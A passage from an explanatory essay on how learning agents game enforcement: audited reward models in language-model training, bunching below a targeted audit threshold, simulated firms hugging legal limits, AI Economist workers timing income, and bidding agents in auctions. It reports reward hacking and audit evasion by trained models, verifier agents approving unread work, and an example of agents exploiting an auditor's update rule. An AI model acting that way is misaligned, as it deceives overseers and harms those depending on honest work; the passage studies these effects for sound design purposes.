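
The win rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Becker's model instead predicts equal deterrence across the three rows with fines, because they have the same expected fine per unit of excess rent.

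The running example suggests why learning agents might respond this way. A fine of 20 on 12% of jobs and a fine of 200 on 1.2% of jobs both cost A and B an average of 2.4 per skipped check. But after 50 skipped checks, they have a 55% chance of never having paid the larger fine, compared with less than 1% for the smaller one. Most pairs would therefore learn at first that skipping the check is profitable. When a large fine arrives, it can distort the learning. In the experiment, a few heavily fined responses dominated some training updates.

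Part of the improvement may also come from the information in an audit. When Wang and colleagues audited 5% of responses, the win rate rose by 1.4 points without fines and 4.3 points with them. They didn't repeat this comparison at 20%, where four times as many responses were rewarded according to their true quality, so information could account for more of the gain there.

They also tried targeted audits, which checked a response if the main reward model scored it much higher than a reward model from another family did. This produced a win rate of 73.1%, the highest of any partial audit. But responses just below the threshold were 3.7% more common than expected from a smooth curve, compared with 0.1% under random audits. Economists call this bunching and see it among taxpayers whose incomes fall just below a point where the tax rate rises. The difference in bunching between the two audits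 could be due to chance (95% interval −0.2 to 7.6 points). Any evasion was small, since the share of audited responses rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%.

Two common remedies did worse than no audits. Penalizing long responses lowered the win rate to 60.4%, and using the lower of two reward models' scores lowered it to 61.4%. More training data for the reward model was more useful. In a separate test that picked the highest-scoring of 64 responses, the capture index fell from 0.42 with 5,000 training examples to 0.17 with 80,000.

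The trained models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters. A more capable model might find strategies that these did not and learn to avoid an audit threshold more completely. The audits also required a trustworthy measure of quality, which is harder to obtain when the model in training has more knowledge than its auditor.

### Clear rules and the edge of the law

A clear rule is easier to follow, but its edge may also be easier to find. Under an approach called Rules as Code, governments write legal obligations in a form that software can interpret. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, simulates how firms might respond. Eighty firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rule requires to openly breaking it, and adjust by Q-learning over 240 periods. Firm $i$'s conduct has a risk level $r_{it}$, which is legal up to the limit $\theta_t$. The main measure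 is the share of firms just inside the limit:

$$B_t=\frac1N\sum_i\mathbf 1\{0\le\theta_t-r_{it}\le 0.045\}.$$

The table gives averages from the last 30% of each run. "Rule churn" measures how much the regulator changed the rules.

| Rule | Just inside the limit | Over the limit | Consumer harm | Rule churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 0.367 | 0.223 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Clear and fixed | 0.411 | 0.271 | 0.202 | 0 |
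| Clear, with adaptive updates | 0.409 | 0.224 | 0.194 | 0.244 |
| Clear, set by a learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.185 | 0.183 | 3.111 |
| Clear, with anti-gaming updates | 0.380 | 0.211 | 0.177 | 0.200 |

The adaptive regulator changes the limit and the audit rate when it observes more harm or more firms near the limit. This slightly reduced harm, but many firms moved to the edge of the new limit. The anti-gaming version also randomly varies each firm's chance of being audited, and it reviews firms when a noisy, partly delayed signal suggests they are causing harm. The expected number of audits stays the same.

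The review of harm accounted for most of the improvement. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with both additions, 0.179 without the random variation and 0.197 without the review. Measuring outcomes doesn't always help, though, since agents that earned points for correct verdicts learned to approve work they hadn't read. Even the best clear rule only brought harm back to about the level of the vague one.

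Much of this result follows from the simulation's assumptions. Ordinary compliance costs a firm 0.145 and causes 0.06 of harm, while an aggressive strategy near the limit costs 0.042 and causes 0.165. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from data on a real industry. The simulation also assumes that clearer rules make firms adjust faster and copy profitable rivals more often. The share of firms just inside the limit was 0.376 when only the enforcement signal became more precise, and 0.413 when all the assumed effects of clarity applied. Most of the increase came from the assumptions other than the more precise signal.

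The measure also depends on what counts as "just inside". With a band of 0.080 instead of 0.045, the gap between clear and vague rules shrank from 0.045 to 0.012, and the benefit of the anti-gaming updates disappeared. Sanctions also seem to have been weak, because even with higher penalties, open noncompliance still had a 48.5% share under the clear fixed rule. The simulation shows that a clear rule could encourage firms to move towards its edge, but not how often real firms would.

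### Agents that timed their income

An earlier experiment, *The AI Economist* (2020), gave its agents more room to discover a response for themselves. Four simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, build houses and pay income tax. Each run has ten tax periods, and a neural network called the planner sets the tax rates at the start of each period. The planner learns to maximise equality multiplied by total income, while each worker learns to maximise its own after-tax earnings minus the effort it puts in.

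The workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduced their average tax rate. If the tax is 50% on the first 100 coins earned in a period and 20% on anything above, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 50 + 50 = 100. One who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays 50 + 20 = 70. The planner's schedule similarly had lower rates on incomes between about 160 and 510 coins than on higher incomes.

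Despite this tax gaming, the planner's objective ended up 16% higher than under the best alternative, a tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez designed for a single period. The planner trained alongside the workers, so it could learn from how they timed their income. A later paper with the same main title, *The AI Economist* (2021), also reports welfare gains despite such gaming.

### Agents that miss the intended equilibrium

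A designer may also choose a rule that makes honesty the best strategy, but find that the agents don't learn to be honest. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the rivals do. Economists call such an auction strategy-proof.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran this auction 30 times with each of two language models. Three bidders had private values such as 40, 65 and 90. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid exactly its value every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Yet the bidder with the highest value won every auction with both models, so checking only who won would not have revealed the difference.

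The deviations were mostly small, with an average bid about 1 below the true value. They didn't affect profit if the next-highest bid was 65, because any bid above 65 wins at the same price. With closer competition, they could reduce profit. A bidder with a value of 90 that bids 80 would lose to a rival at 85 and miss a profit of 5. If it bids 100 against a rival at 95, it would win but pay 5 more than the item is worth to it. Albayaydh and Zhao tested only two small models from one family, and the auctions gave the models no chance to learn from experience.

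More experience doesn't necessarily produce truthful bids. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied two no-regret learners that bid in a long series of second-price auctions. One valued the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. The higher-value bidder soon won every time, but it paid about 0.27 on average instead of the 0.5 it would have paid if both had bid truthfully. Once the lower-value bidder always loses, all its bids earn 0, so it has no reason to learn to bid its full value. This outcome is also an equilibrium, and it earns the seller less than the truthful one. A designer who considered only the truthful equilibrium would have missed it.

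Bidders therefore also lose the incentive to be honest with their own agents. A bidder who values the item at 0.4 should lose to a rival who values it at 0.5. But if they tell their agent it is worth 1, the agent wins at an average price of about 0.27, for an average gain of about 0.13. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) shows that the auction is also unstable if bidders can pay each other. The stronger bidder could pay the weaker one a little to bid 0 and save up to 0.5, at the expense of the seller, who has no say in the deal.

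Kolumbus and Nisan found the opposite in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. For a broad class of no-regret learners, if play settles down, the bidder with the higher value wins and pays about the second-highest value, so owners have no reason to lie to their bidding agents about their values.

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, found that first-price auctions drew lower bids from Q-learners than second-price auctions did. Two bidders each valued the item at 1 and took part in a million auctions. The bidders learned to bid close to 1 in second-price auctions, but their average bid in first-price auctions was only 0.24.

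Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to what the winner gains by changing its bid. In a first-price auction, the winner pays less if it outbids its rival by only a small step. After a period of experimenting, this gives the higher bidder a reason to lower its bid towards the other's, which helps the two agents settle on low bids again. In a second-price auction, the winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it gains nothing by bidding closer to its rival.

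Bids also depend on what the agents learn from each auction. Suppose both bid 0.3 until one tries 0.4 and starts winning, and the other follows. Each agent updates its payoff estimate only for the bid it just made, so both still have a high estimate for 0.3 and eventually return to it. If the auctioneer reveals the lowest bid that would have won, each agent can work out that 0.3 would now earn nothing. When agents had this information, their bids rose to competitive levels. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to the first-price format.

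An auditor can use information in a similar way by publishing its audit rate and fine, which lets A and B calculate what skipping the check would cost them. If the auditor keeps these secret, A and B have to find out by skipping checks, and C loses 10 each time.

The findings on second-price auctions may differ partly because bidders had unequal values in one experiment and equal values in the other. The better format also depends on the bidding algorithm. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat 2023, updated March 2026) compared several kinds of bidder. With Q-learners that had constant values, the format made almost no difference to revenue. Second-price auctions earned more with contextual bandits, which use information about each auction to choose a bid. First-price auctions earned more with algorithms that spread a fixed budget over many auctions, as those on large advertising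 platforms do. A designer who tested a format on one kind of learner could choose the wrong format for another. Without budget limits, the number of bidders affected revenue more than the format did.

### When the rule learns too

The designer can also keep changing the rule as agents find its weaknesses. In He's simulation, the learning regulator reduced the share of firms over the limit from 27.1% to 18.5%. Wang and colleagues cite research in which repeated rounds of training with human feedback reduced exploitation of reward models, though each round reduced it less than the one before.

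How often the auditor should update the rule depends on how quickly the agents learn. Suppose every new rule has a loophole that A and B need 200 jobs to find, and they work cleanly until then. Afterwards, each job lowers welfare by 10 − 1.8 = 8.2. A new rule brings another 200 clean jobs, so it is worth spending up to 8.2 × 200 = 1,640 to design and announce it. Changing the rule before they find the loophole would add cost without preventing harm. If A and B learned ten times faster, each new rule would be worth only 164, and the auditor would need one ten times as often.

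This assumes that A and B follow each new rule as soon as they hear of it. If they have to learn from fines, frequent changes may leave them too little time to discover that clean work earns them more. The planner and workers in *The AI Economist* had a similar problem, because whenever one side learned, it changed which choices were best for the other. To keep training stable, the researchers first trained the workers without taxes and then gradually raised the highest rate that the planner could set. They also encouraged the planner to vary its rates, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains as a way to teach workers to respond to many different taxes. A regulator could rarely prepare agents this carefully when they are already in use.

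More frequent rule changes also don't guarantee a better result. The learning regulator in He's simulation changed its rules about 13 times as much as the ordinary adaptive one, yet consumers suffered slightly more harm than under the anti-gaming updates. He suggests that this regulator may have been undertrained and that its objective didn't fully capture the value of stability.

Agents can also exploit the way a rule changes. Suppose the auditor audits 12% of jobs in the month after it finds a violation and 5% in the month after it finds none. The fine is 20. At 12%, A and B earn 10 from clean work and 9.6 from skipping the check, so they work cleanly. The auditor then lowers the rate to 5%. Skipping the check now earns 11, so they skip it for a month. With 100 jobs a month, the auditor almost certainly finds a violation and raises the rate again.

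The pair averages 10.5 per job, and C loses 5. The auditor checks 8.5% of jobs on average, although a constant rate just above 10% would have kept every job clean. The pair can exploit the auditor's updating rule without understanding it, because a learner that observes the current audit rate only has to discover which way of working earns more at each rate.

Keeping the rule secret would make it harder to exploit, but agents can't comply with a rule they don't know. He recommends randomising which firms get a review while keeping the law public, and giving firms reasons and a chance to challenge the result. Random audits at a constant 12% don't need secrecy either, because A and B gain nothing by skipping the check even if they know the rate. They might still switch to a harm the rule doesn't cover, such as using D's server.
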